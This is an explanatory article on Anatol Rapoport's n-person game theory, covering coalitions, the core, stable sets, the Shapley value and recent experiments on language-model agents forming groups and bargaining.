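# Rapoport's N-Person Game Theory and Cooperation among Many Agents, Human and Artificial

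## Rapoport's work and the step from two players to many

Anatol Rapoport (1911–2007) was a mathematician and peace researcher who studied why people who would all gain from cooperating often fail to do so. His main tool was game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Most of his best-known work concerns two players. In his 1970 book *N-Person Game Theory*, which Dover reprinted in 2013, Rapoport turned to n-person games, which have three or more players. When there are three players, two can combine against the third, and much of the theory is about who will combine with whom and how they will share what they win.

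Rapoport came from Lozovaya, in today's Ukraine, and arrived in Chicago with his parents in 1922. Kopelman's *Tit for Tat and Beyond* (2019) recounts that he trained as a pianist in Vienna and gave concerts in Europe before switching to mathematics and earning his doctorate in it at the University of Chicago in 1941. His first scientific papers, in 1947, were mathematical models of parasitism and symbiosis. Schwaninger's obituary, *Anatol Rapoport (May 22, 1911–January 20, 2007)* (2007), treats those papers as an early form of his work on conflict and cooperation among people, which occupied most of Rapoport's career.

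Rapoport joined the University of Michigan in 1955 and, while there, moved from biology to the study of war and peace. In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) he distinguished fights, which are chains of unplanned reactions, from games, which the parties conduct rationally within fixed constraints, and debates, in which each side tries to change the other's mind. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1965), which he wrote with Albert Chammah, reports their experiments of 1962–64. *N-Person Game Theory* is the sequel to his *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966). In March 1965 he helped to organise the first teach-in against the Vietnam War, an all-night programme of lectures and seminars that drew about 3,000 students. He left for the University of Toronto in 1970 because he wanted to live in a country with no ambition to be a great power. Many people know him only for tit for tat, the rule of cooperating first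 and then copying the other player's last choice.

A second "A. Rapoport" appears throughout the literature on many-player games, so citations to the two are easy to confuse. Amnon Rapoport (1936–2022), a psychologist who also ran experiments with groups, was once a postdoctoral researcher under Anatol, and the two wrote an article together in 1966. Kopelman reports that they looked into their family origins but could not establish whether they were related.

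### Players, payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

A mathematical game has *players*, who make the decisions. Each player has *strategies*, complete plans that cover every situation the player might face. Each outcome gives each player a *payoff*, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. These elements completely define a game in its normal form, according to *Game Theory*, an entry at Encyclopedia.com. Payoffs can stand for money, years of freedom or prestige, and turning such things into numbers is usually the weakest step. A reviewer of Rapoport's books warned in The New York Review of Books in 1970 that exact figures can hide how rough the underlying estimates are.

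In a *zero-sum game* one side's gain is always the other side's loss, as in chess. An *equilibrium* (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discovered the game in 1950, and Albert Tucker is usually credited with the story that goes with it. The police hold two prisoners apart, and each must decide whether to confess. Rapoport tells the story in a short text, also titled *Prisoner's Dilemma*, which his son Anthony posted online in 2020 under the heading *Rationality and Social Traps*. In his version, each prisoner gets one year if neither confesses and three years if both do. The table uses illustrative figures for the other two cases,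 in which the only prisoner to confess goes free and the one who stayed silent serves five years.

| Years in prison | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 5, B: 0 |
| **A confesses** | A: 0, B: 5 | A: 3, B: 3 |

If prisoner B stays silent, prisoner A serves one year by staying silent and none by confessing. If B confesses, A serves five years by staying silent and three by confessing. Confessing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both confess and serve three years each when they could have served one. Mutual confession is the game's only equilibrium. A prisoner who alone switched to silence would serve five years instead of three. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium because either prisoner could avoid the one-year sentence by confessing.

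In game theory, a player *cooperates* by taking the action that serves the group (here, silence) and *defects* by taking the one that serves the player but harms the group. Only the order of the prison terms matters, not their exact lengths. The game is not zero-sum, because the two prisoners serve a combined two, five or six years depending on what they choose, so they can gain or lose jointly.

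Rapoport and Chammah had pairs of students play a version of this game for money 300 times in a row, without communicating. By the end, more than half of the pairs of men had settled into steady cooperation, according to The New York Review of Books. Pairs of women cooperated less, for reasons the reviewer found unclear. Some players kept cooperating against an opponent who constantly defected, and these "martyr" runs failed about two and a half times as often as they converted the opponent. The results show that the equilibrium of the single game is a poor forecast of what a pair will do after a few hundred rounds. They don't show that people misunderstand the single game, because repetition lets a player answer a defection in the next round.

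### Individual and collective rationality

Rapoport comments that the prisoners in the story were individually rational but not collectively rational when they confessed. *Individual rationality* means choosing what is best for oneself, given what the others may do. *Collective rationality* means choosing so that the group reaches an outcome with no alternative that is better for everyone.

He then supposes that the prisoners can talk beforehand. They would agree not to confess, since both gain from the agreement, but he adds in *Prisoner's Dilemma* that this does not necessarily resolve the dilemma. The agreement changes none of the payoffs in the table, so once the prisoners are back in separate cells, each still does better by confessing, even if he fully trusts the other to keep his promise.

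It therefore matters whether players can make binding agreements. In a *cooperative game* they can, for example through a contract that a court will enforce. In a noncooperative game they can talk and make promises, but each remains free to break them. "Cooperative" refers to the agreements available, not to how kindly the players behave, so firms that sign an enforceable pact to ruin a competitor are playing a cooperative game.

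The trap doesn't require selfishness either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that when the members of a group each pursue their goals rationally, whatever those goals are, they may all achieve less than if they had not. For example, two charities with different causes could spend most of their budgets outbidding each other for the same donors.

In an unpublished lecture that Kopelman reproduces, Rapoport concluded that the main trouble was the belief that rational choices are those that seem to be in one's own interest, and he blamed the same belief for the arms race. This conclusion goes beyond what can be shown mathematically. An orthodox game theorist can reply that defection remains the better choice whatever the other player does, and that someone who would rather cooperate than exploit a cooperator has different payoffs and so is playing a different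 game. Collective rationality identifies the outcome a group should want, but it doesn't by itself give an individual prisoner a reason to stay silent. For that, Rapoport's position needs a further premise, perhaps that two people in the same position will reason alike.

### What a third player changes

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players have no reason to ally, because their combined winnings are always zero. Three players can form three pairs. The number of possible *coalitions*, groups of players who coordinate their choices, grows quickly as players are added. Counting single players and the whole group, there are 7 with three players and 1,023 with ten.

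John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the field with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), examined this step with what they called the simple majority game of three persons. Each player secretly names one of the other two. If two players name each other, they form a couple and receive half a unit each, while the excluded player loses one unit. If no couple forms, nobody wins or loses.

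There are eight combinations of choices. A couple forms in six of them, two for each possible pair, and in the other two the players name each other in a circle. All six combinations with a couple are equilibria, because a member of the couple gains nothing by naming the third player instead, and the excluded player loses one unit whomever he names. Equilibrium, which gave a single answer in the prisoner's dilemma, therefore rules out only the circles here. It doesn't determine which two players end up together, and the rules can't either, since they treat all three players alike.

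Something outside the rules has to determine which two players pair up. The book's table of contents, which the Mathematical Association of America reproduces, lists this point as "Necessity of 'understandings'". Two players who agree beforehand to name each other can both expect to win, and neither has a reason to back out afterwards. In this respect, cooperation is easier in the majority game than in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by breaking the agreement.

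The difficulty returns when the excluded player starts to bargain. Suppose players 1 and 2 have an understanding. Player 3, who stands to lose a whole unit, can offer player 2 a tenth of a unit on top of the usual half. Player 2 would then have 0.6 and player 3 would have 0.4, leaving both better off than before. Player 1 is now left out and can make a counter-offer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern discuss such "compensations" under their next headings. Unlike the understanding itself, a payment due after the game has to be enforced, which is why the theory of coalitions usually assumes binding agreements. A later concept, the core, was designed to test whether any division of the winnings can survive every such counter-offer.

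### Three levels of analysis

In *Levels of Game-theoretic Analysis*, the opening chapter of the 1970 book, Rapoport aims to move attention from theories of one particular game to a general theory of conflict situations. He expected readers who make decisions for a living to hope, mistakenly, that game theory would tell them what to decide, and the chapter begins with this misunderstanding. The theory of chess does offer that kind of help. Analysts can prove that a player with the only remaining rook wins by following certain rules, and they rely on several centuries of experience for positions too complex to work out.

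Rapoport's second chapter is titled "Three-level Analysis of Elementary Games". The survey *An Overview of the Mathematical Theory of Games* lists extensive form, normal form and characteristic function form as the field's basic models, and the majority game can be written in all three.

The extensive form of a game is a tree of possible moves that records who moves when and what each player knows at that point. The tree for the majority game has eight end points, while the one for chess is far too large to draw. A game's tree contains everything the rules allow and nothing else, so negotiations before the game appear only if the analyst includes them as moves.

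**By whole strategies.** Normal form replaces the tree with a table of payoffs for every combination of complete plans, like the prisoners' table above. The table omits the order of events. For chess, it is a huge grid of wins, draws and losses that doesn't show the moves and positions that interest a chess player. For the prisoner's dilemma, it leaves out little, because each prisoner makes one choice without seeing the other's.

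A characteristic function describes a game by what coalitions can secure. It is a rule *v* that gives each possible coalition *S* the total *v(S)* it can secure by itself. In the majority game, *v* is −1 for a single player, 1 for any pair and 0 for all three together. The function leaves out the naming of partners and the even split because it keeps only the pair's total. *Game Theory and Strategic Interaction*, another entry at Encyclopedia.com, notes that this form applies only to games that permit coalitions.

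The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the last step removes. If a year in prison counts as −1, each prisoner can secure −3 alone by confessing, and the two together can secure −2 in total by staying silent. In this form the pair does much better than two separate prisoners, and there is no dilemma, because the model assumes that agreements hold and so leaves out the temptation to break them. The totals are also minimums, which a coalition can secure even if everyone outside works against it. Outsiders have reason to do that in a zero-sum game, but in other games they might have to hurt themselves to do it, and what a coalition can actually expect may depend on how the outsiders group themselves. Games "in partition function form", the subject of the book's ninth chapter, allow for this dependence.

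### What Rapoport thought game theory was for

Rapoport wrote several books on game theory but expected little practical advice from it. In *Fights, Games, and Debates*, in a passage that Kopelman quotes, he gave it two important uses. It stimulates people to think about conflict in a new way, and it leads to "genuine impasses", conflicts for which its axioms are insufficient even in theory. People who care about such a conflict then have to look for another framework. The prisoner's dilemma is a good example, because everyone who follows the reasoning regrets the result even though each step is sound.

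The summary of Rapoport's 1962 article in Scientific American, *The Use and Misuse of Game Theory*, states his belief that game theory cannot solve the problems of human conflict but can teach people what they must do to solve them rationally. In *Two-Person Game Theory* he called its limitations as a guide to rational decision severe and, in his opinion, insuperable, and compared its value to that of psychology as a source of insight. In *Game Theory Defined*, Rapoport (1992) discussed a critique by Aaron Wildavsky and distinguished sharply between normative theory, which derives what a rational player would do from a definition of "rational", and descriptive theory, which tries to predict what people will do. He held that normative results are not predictions. Simpson (2018), in *Game Theory and Peace Research*, describes how Rapoport used simple games in the classroom to generate ideas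 about peace.

Rapoport's main target was the nuclear strategists of the Cold War. He thought they treated relations between the United States and the Soviet Union as a zero-sum game when both countries could gain from restraint. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed with him about the strategists but observed that the exposition of game theory in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) contributes nothing to the political argument that follows it. The reviewer acknowledged that Rapoport never claimed it did.

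The same review makes the deeper complaint that a payoff, being a single number, cannot represent mixed feelings. People often regret harming an opponent they like but harm him just as much. If a theorist included the regret in the payoffs, such a player would be indistinguishable from one who is merely less hostile.

### The plan of the 1970 book

Rapoport wrote *N-Person Game Theory* for readers with little mathematics, and it starts by introducing the necessary notation, mainly from set theory. Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957) had already given six chapters to games with more than two players and three to two-person games. Shapley's *n-Person Game Theory* (1968), the text of a talk at the RAND Corporation, listed the concepts then in use, including the core, the value, stable sets and bargaining sets.

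Part I of Rapoport's book has eleven chapters. It begins with the levels of analysis, then covers individual and group rationality, followed by proposals for how a game among many players might end: the von Neumann–Morgenstern solution, the Shapley value, the bargaining set and the kernel. The remaining chapters cover restrictions on how players may regroup, partition functions, a comparison between two-person and n-person theory, and a bargaining model by the economist John Harsanyi.

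The nine chapters of Part II cover applications. Rapoport begins with small and large markets, then discusses legislatures and the power of coalitions. Three of the last four chapters concern behaviour. They cover experiments that the theory suggests, the behavioural scientist's view of the theory, and "So Long Sucker", a game of alliances and betrayals that he offers as a do-it-yourself experiment. No chapter title refers to repeated play or a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

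## Which coalitions can hold together

Two players who can make binding agreements have only one coalition to form, and the theory assumes they will form it. Rapoport wrote in *N-person Cooperative Games* (1998) that the main problem is then how to share the proceeds. With three players, nobody can settle the shares before knowing who will join, because a player who dislikes an offer can look for other partners.

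### Side payments and imputations

Theorists usually assume that the characteristic function *v*, the rule that gives the total each coalition can secure by itself, is *superadditive*. For any two coalitions *S* and *T* with no member in common,

*v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T)*.

In words, merging two coalitions never lowers the total they can secure. The usual justification is that the two groups can go on acting as they would have apart. The assumption fails when running a larger group takes extra resources, such as time for meetings or messages. If it holds, the *grand coalition*, which contains all the players, can secure at least as much as the players could by splitting into smaller coalitions. Much of the theory therefore concerns how to divide the grand coalition's total, *v(N)*, in a way that everyone will accept.

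A single total for a coalition is meaningful only if its members can share it as they like. They share it through *side payments*, which are transfers of money or something else that everyone values alike. If a joint plan brings one partner 10 and the other nothing, a side payment of 4 leaves them with 6 and 4. Without side payments, a coalition has only a list of possible outcomes, and it may be unable to compensate a member who loses under the best one. Luce and Raiffa begin their chapter on characteristic functions with side payments and include a section of criticism. In their preface, they call the theory of games beyond the two-person zero-sum case "conceptually difficult and not fully satisfactory".

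Somebody also has to enforce the payments. No outside power can hold sovereign states to an agreement they wish to leave. Software agents are easier to bind, according to *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026). They can place collateral in escrow, post bonds that they forfeit on leaving, or let a shared protocol carry out the agreement, so whether their agreements are binding is partly a design choice. The paper recommends agreements that end only when all the parties want them to. It also recommends dividing the gain expected over an agreement's whole future instead of each period's gain, although this alone does not guarantee an efficient result if any party can leave. Agents bound in this way could also form a cartel, a danger covered in the later discussion of harm to outsiders.

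An *imputation* gives each player a share so that the shares add up to exactly *v(N)* and no player receives less than they could secure alone. The second condition is individual rationality applied to shares. The theories below select from among the imputations.

### Why every division of the majority game can be overturned

In the three-person majority game, any two players, or all three together, can take a total of 1, and a single player gets 0. This is the game of naming partners from the previous section, with one unit added to each player's payoff and the result divided by three. These changes do not affect any player's reasons for choosing partners, and von Neumann and Morgenstern call games related in this way strategically equivalent.

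An imputation here is any set of three non-negative shares that add up to 1. The two smallest shares always add up to at most two thirds. The players who hold them can take 1 by themselves, which gives them at least a third more to divide between them. Two players can therefore improve on any division, including the equal one. The table shows one possible series of offers.

| Offer | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
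|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Players 1 and 2 leave together | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Player 3 wins over player 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Player 1 wins over player 3 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Player 2 wins over player 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both members of each new pair do better than they did in the row before, but the last offer repeats the second row, so the bargaining could continue indefinitely. People would stop somewhere, perhaps at a deadline or with a partner they trust, but we can't predict where from the characteristic function.

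This kind of improvement is called *domination*. One imputation dominates another through a coalition *S* if every member of *S* receives more in the first and their total in the first is no more than *v(S)*. Each row after the first dominates the one above it. Domination can be circular, so it doesn't rank divisions from worst to best.

### The core

The *core* is the set of imputations that no coalition can improve on for all its members by leaving. A division is in the core if every coalition *S* already receives at least *v(S)* in total. Write *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃* for the shares in the majority game. The pairs then impose three conditions:

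*x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1*

*x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1*

*x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1*

Each share appears twice, so adding the conditions gives *2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3*. The shares would have to total at least 1.5, but only 1 is available, so the core is empty.

The same addition works for larger groups. Suppose that five players divide 1 by majority vote, so that any three of them can take it all. Each of the ten possible trios must then receive at least 1 to have no reason to break away. Each player belongs to six trios, so adding the ten conditions shows that six times the total must be at least 10. The total would have to be at least 10/6, or about 1.67, but only 1 is available. The core is therefore empty, as before, because too many groups can each claim everything.

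The core depends on how strong the smaller coalitions are compared with the whole. If a pair could take only 0.6, the three conditions would require a total of 0.9, and the equal division would more than satisfy them. If the players could gain nothing unless all three cooperated, every imputation would be in the core, including one that gave everything to a single player.

The core is especially useful for analyzing a market with one seller and two buyers, a standard example in both early textbooks. Suppose the seller owns a painting that is worth nothing to her, buyer A would pay up to 3 for it, and buyer B would pay up to 2. The seller and A can create a gain of 3, the seller and B can create 2, and the two buyers can create nothing without her. All three together can still create only 3. The seller and A must receive at least 3 between them, which leaves B with nothing. The seller and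 B must receive at least 2 between them, so the seller must get at least 2. In the core, then, A buys the painting at a price between 2 and 3, and the most B would pay sets the lower limit. If B were also willing to pay 3, the only division in the core would give the entire gain to the seller, because the core tests whether a division is stable, not whether it is fair.

A Nash equilibrium is a similar test for single players. In *Lectures on Game Theory*, Aumann interprets an equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement, one that neither side gains by violating. The core is a harder test to pass because it allows whole groups to leave, but it assumes that the members of a departing group will keep their own agreement. In the majority game, two players can object to the equal division by taking half each, but the third player can immediately offer one of them more. Their objection still excludes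 the equal division from the core. One could reasonably reply that an objection shouldn't disqualify a division if the agreement behind it won't last. The bargaining set, one of the proposals in the next section, develops this reply by allowing counter-objections.

### Stable sets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own answer was to look for a set of divisions that stand or fall together. They called such a set a *solution*, and later writers usually call it a *stable set*. It has to meet two conditions:

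- **Internal stability:** no imputation in the set dominates another imputation in the set.
- **External stability:** every imputation outside the set is dominated by at least one imputation in it.

An imputation in a stable set may be dominated by one outside it, but some member of the set dominates that outside imputation in turn. The idea is that players who know this have less reason to object in the first place. Any imputation in the core belongs to every stable set, because nothing dominates it and external stability requires every imputation outside the set to be dominated by a member.

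The three members of the majority game's symmetric stable set are (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). Moving from one of these to another benefits only the previous outsider, because one member of the old pair loses a half and the other still receives a half. One player alone can secure nothing, so no member of the set dominates another. The set is also externally stable. In any other imputation, at least two players receive less than a half, because two shares of a half or more would use up the whole sum and make the division one of the original three. Those two players can form a pair and take a half each, so a member of the set dominates that imputation. The stable set matches the obvious guess that some pair will form and share equally, but it doesn't identify which pair.

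Other stable sets are *discriminatory*. In these, player 3 gets a fixed share *c*, which can be any amount that is at least 0 and less than ½, and the set consists of every possible division of the remaining 1 − *c* between players 1 and 2. Moving from one of these divisions to another leaves player 3's share unchanged, and whatever player 1 gains player 2 loses, so no two players prefer the same change.

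The proof of external stability has two cases. If a division outside the set gives player 3 more than *c*, players 1 and 2 have less than 1 − *c* between them and can both do better by switching to a division in the set. If it gives player 3 less than *c*, at least one of the others has less than 1 − *c*, since they cannot both have more than half. That player and player 3 can both do better by supporting the division that gives player 3 *c* and the new partner the rest. The argument fails when *c* reaches ½, so the excluded player's share must stay below ½.

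The rules of the game treat all three players alike, so they don't explain why player 3, rather than another player, gets the fixed share. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a solution as an accepted "standard of behavior" in a society. On this reading, player 3 might belong to a group that custom excludes from the bargaining, and *c* is the share custom allows its members. The mathematics shows that a discriminatory custom can be as self-consistent as an equal one, but it does not justify the discrimination.

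However, this is a very weak prediction. Any of the three players can be the one with the fixed share, and *c* can be any number in its range, so the game has infinitely many solutions. Every imputation belongs to at least one of them, because someone always receives less than a half, and that share can serve as *c*. For example, player 3 receives 0.1 in the imputation (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so this division belongs to the discriminatory set with *c* = 0.1. A single outcome could therefore never refute the theory. An observer would have to watch the same group many times, work out which divisions it treats as acceptable, and see whether they form a stable set.

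For more than twenty years, no one knew whether every game has at least one stable set. *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution* (Lucas, 1968) showed that a certain ten-player game has none. *On Solutions for n-Person Games* (Lucas, 1968) describes an eight-player game in which no stable set has the symmetry of the characteristic function, so the game has no counterpart to the symmetric stable set of the majority game.

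The counterexamples show that the two conditions can't both hold in every game, so the conditions can't be a general account of where bargaining ends. This doesn't mean that ten people would be unable to agree on anything. In a tentative Alignment Forum post, *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, Nisan (2021) proposes a generalisation that always exists and allows players to hold different beliefs.

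### The search for a good partition

If large groups take a lot of resources to run, the grand coalition may be a poor arrangement, and someone has to work out which smaller groups would do better. A *partition*, or coalition structure, places every player in exactly one coalition. Three players have five partitions: everyone apart, everyone together, and three ways of pairing two players and leaving the third alone. The number of partitions grows quickly as players are added.

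| Players | Possible coalitions | Possible partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 63 | 203 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 51.7 trillion |

The first column of results already poses a difficulty for the core, which has a condition for every coalition. Writing down the characteristic function of an arbitrary game with twenty players takes more than a million numbers. In practice, researchers calculate coalition values from a formula or estimate them as needed.

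Computer scientists call the search for the partition with the highest total value *coalition structure generation*. One method is dynamic programming, which starts with the smallest coalitions and works upwards. For each coalition, the program compares the coalition's value with the highest total it could get by splitting the coalition in two, using stored results for the parts. When it has done this for the grand coalition, it has found the best partition. The work grows roughly as 3 to the power of the number of players, so twenty players need a few billion steps instead of trillions. The program must store a result in memory for every coalition.

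Another method sorts the partitions by the sizes of their groups. Ten players have only 42 such patterns, for example one group of seven and one of three. No partition with that pattern can be worth more than the highest value of any group of seven plus the highest value of any group of three. The best partition may fall short of this ceiling, because those two groups may overlap. The program can discard every pattern whose ceiling is below the value of the best partition it has found so far. How much searching this avoids depends on the game.

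A program that may run out of time can first secure a rough guarantee on the quality of its answer. With ten players, it starts by checking the grand coalition and the 511 ways of splitting it in two. Every possible coalition appears in at least one of these 512 partitions. The best partition overall has at most ten coalitions, so its most valuable coalition is worth at least a tenth of that partition's value. If no coalition has a negative value, the best of the 512 must also be worth at least a tenth of the optimum. This guarantee is modest, but it requires checking fewer than one partition in 200, and the program can keep improving on it while time remains.

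### Hedonic games

The highest total is the right target for a planner who can assign everyone to a group. When agents choose for themselves, the partition with the highest total may include someone who would rather be in another group. This situation can be modeled as a *hedonic game*, in which each agent has preferences over the groups it could belong to and cares only about who is in its own group. Friends choosing tables at a dinner are roughly in this position if they care only about who sits at their own table.

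A partition can be stable in several ways. It is *Nash-stable* if no agent wants to move to another existing group or be alone, even if it could join without permission. It is *individually stable* if every move an agent wants to make would harm a member of the group it would join. It is *core-stable* if no set of agents would all strictly prefer to leave and form a new group together.

The majority game becomes a hedonic game if every winning coalition must share equally. Each member of a pair then receives a half, each member of the grand coalition receives a third, and a player alone receives nothing. The grand coalition is Nash-stable, because anyone who left alone would lose their third. It is not core-stable, because two players would both gain by leaving together. A pair that leaves one player out is not Nash-stable, because the outsider would like to join. It is core-stable, because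 the outsider can't offer either member more than the half they already have. Fixing the shares in advance stops the endless bidding but leaves one player with nothing.

Fixed shares do not guarantee a Nash-stable partition. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a highly capable agent and a weaker one who would split the value of any joint group equally. Alone, the strong agent gets 0.85 and the weak one 0.25, while together they get about 0.32 each. The weak agent therefore wants to join the strong one when they are apart, and the strong agent wants to leave when they are together. Since these are the only two partitions, neither is Nash-stable. The separate arrangement is still individually stable, because the weak agent's arrival would harm the strong one.

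Finding a Nash-stable partition is also NP-hard in general hedonic games, so no known method is fast on every large case. Checking whether a given partition is Nash-stable is much easier, taking about 30 comparisons for six agents.

### Language-model agents choosing their groups

Guo and colleagues tested whether language-model agents settle into stable groups. They used six agents, two each running 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The agents had to form groups to answer questions requiring mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, every agent stated whether it wanted to move, and one agent could move. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. They ran 400 episodes for each of six methods, 2,400 in all.

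The researchers mainly varied how they asked the agents about their preferences. Random assignment produced a Nash-stable partition in 28.3% of episodes, a direct question in 41.8%, and a request to reason step by step in 58.4%. The researchers' own prompt, Coalition-of-Thought, led the agents through the members' skills, how well these complemented each other, the value of the group and its coordination costs. It produced stability in 73.2% of episodes, though this fell as the group grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. Groups that mixed models answered more questions correctly than groups running a single model, but groups of only GPT-4 or only Claude agents were stable more often.

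To measure stability, the researchers asked each agent three times whether it would prefer any other group and took the majority answer. The percentages therefore describe agents' reported preferences, which can differ from their payoffs. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than making the best choice, because stability rose closely with how often an agent gave the same answer to the same question. Some of this link comes from the measure itself, because an agent that changes its answers is more likely to say it wants to move.

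Under the published payoffs, a group's value is the average, over the three skills, of the best score among its members, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × *k*^1.3 for a group of *k* agents. Members share this value equally. With the skill scores that Guo and colleagues report, each agent would earn between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, less than 0.20 in any pair, and even less in larger groups. The game is therefore not superadditive, and its only Nash-stable partition has all six agents working alone. Yet the average group in the experiment had 2.1 members. If the agents were playing for the published payoffs, many of the partitions described as stable contained a group that every member should have wanted to leave.

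The study also offers a mathematical guarantee that a stable partition exists and that agents will find it quickly. It needs four assumptions:

- Replacing a group member with a more capable agent never lowers the group's value.
- Any move that benefits the agent who makes it also raises the combined value of all the groups. Moves then have to end at some point, because the combined value can't rise forever.
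- Any two groups that an agent could join are worth either the same to it or differ by at least some amount δ.
- Agents choose correctly whenever the difference exceeds a margin of error ε, and ε is less than half of δ.

Guo and colleagues put δ at about 0.08, so the margin of error ε would have to be below 0.04. They measured ε at 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3, and they acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply to these models. Under the published formula, one GPT-4 agent's two best pairings differ in value by less than 0.01, so ε would have to be even smaller, below 0.005.

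A second theorem doesn't require the limit on ε and gives a minimum probability of stability, about 35% in this experiment. It assumes that the agents decide independently. To get the 35% figure, the researchers also used their episodes to estimate the chance that consistent agents reach a stable partition, which came to 0.90. With the theorem's theoretical minimum for that chance, 0.38, the guarantee drops to about 15%.

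*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the study's lead author, reports the same 73.2%, 58.4% and 41.8%, but for a set of games with 4, 8 and 16 agents. In the study itself, 73.2% is the result for six agents, and no experiment has 16. The thesis also gives a different lower bound on the probability of stability, 1 − *nε* − *η*, where *n* is the number of agents, *ε* is here the chance that an agent chooses wrongly within its planning horizon, and *η* allows for choices that need more foresight than the agents have. With eight agents and the thesis's *ε* of 0.157 for GPT-4, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. Guo also notes that a Nash-stable partition may still contain a subgroup that would gain by leaving together, the kind of departure that empties the core of the majority game.

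### Voting rules and agreements that nobody proposes

Changing the voting rule changes which coalitions can act. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One of them proposed a plan from a fixed list, and all three voted. If the plan failed, each group received a known fallback payoff. Under majority rule, any two representatives could pass a plan, as in the majority game, while unanimity gave each one a veto. There were no side payments, so a group that stood to lose from a plan couldn't outbid anyone for a vote.

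GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests under both majority rule and unanimity, with two final offers per game. Each list contained exactly one plan that was better than the fallback for everyone. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited all three groups. The veto protected the potential losers, but in the other 22 cases everyone got the fallback even though the list contained a plan that was better for all three groups.

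Ali then looked for the reason in 60 new games under unanimity, played by the model Qwen3-Next-80B. In one game, the fallback was worth 41 to the proposer, 42 to the second group and 42 to the third. The second group's representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71, the second group vetoed it, and all three received the fallback. The proposer's plan would have been hard to replace under majority rule, since the proposer and the third group both preferred it to every other plan on the list, but it could not pass under unanimity if the second group voted in its own interest. The requested plan would have stayed in place once adopted, because no alternative was better for all three.

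The representative who stood to lose asked for a mutually beneficial plan in all 60 games, but the proposer put one to the vote in only six. A copy of the proposer that could also see how many groups would gain from each plan did so in 31. Choosing a plan at random would have produced about 30. Every mutually beneficial plan that reached a vote passed, so the agreements failed at the proposal stage, which a characteristic function leaves out.

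## How a coalition divides what it wins

Once a coalition has formed, its members still have to share the proceeds. The main theories of sharing give different answers even for three players, and one small game is enough to compare them. A, B and C earn nothing alone, but they can earn money together:

*v(AB) = 90, v(AC) = 80, v(BC) = 70, v(ABC) = 120*

A is in the strongest position because both pairs that include A earn more than B and C earn together. But no player is indispensable, since any two can earn at least 70 without the third.

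### The only division in the core

Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the three shares. In the core, no pair can gain by leaving, so:

*a + b ≥ 90*

*a + c ≥ 80*

*b + c ≥ 70*

Adding the three conditions gives *2(a + b + c) ≥ 240*, so the shares must total at least 120. The three players together earn exactly 120, so each pair must receive exactly what it could earn alone. A and B receive 90, which leaves 30 for C. In the same way, the other two conditions leave 40 for B and 50 for A. The core therefore contains only one division, (50, 40, 30).

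This result is sensitive to the total. If the three together earned 119, the core would be empty. If they earned 130, C's share in the core could be anything from 20 to 40.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each player a share equal to their average contribution. If the players join one at a time, a player's contribution is the amount their arrival adds to the total. That amount depends on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order.

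| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| C, A, B | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| **Average** | **45** | **40** | **35** |

The *Shapley value* of the game is (45, 40, 35). For *n* players, the general formula for player *i* is

*φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

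The sum runs over every coalition *S* that does not contain *i*, including the empty one, and |*S*| is the number of players in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. The second is what *i* adds to *S*. For A, the fraction is one third for the empty coalition, one sixth each for B alone and C alone, and one third for B and C together. A's contributions to these coalitions are 0, 90, 80 and 50, and their average, weighted by these fractions, is again 45.

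The story about arrivals is only a way of calculating. Shapley's justification was a set of four axioms that a rule for sharing should satisfy:

- **Symmetry:** two players receive equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to *v(N)*, the total for all the players.
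- **Additivity:** if the same players take part in two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in the two separate games.

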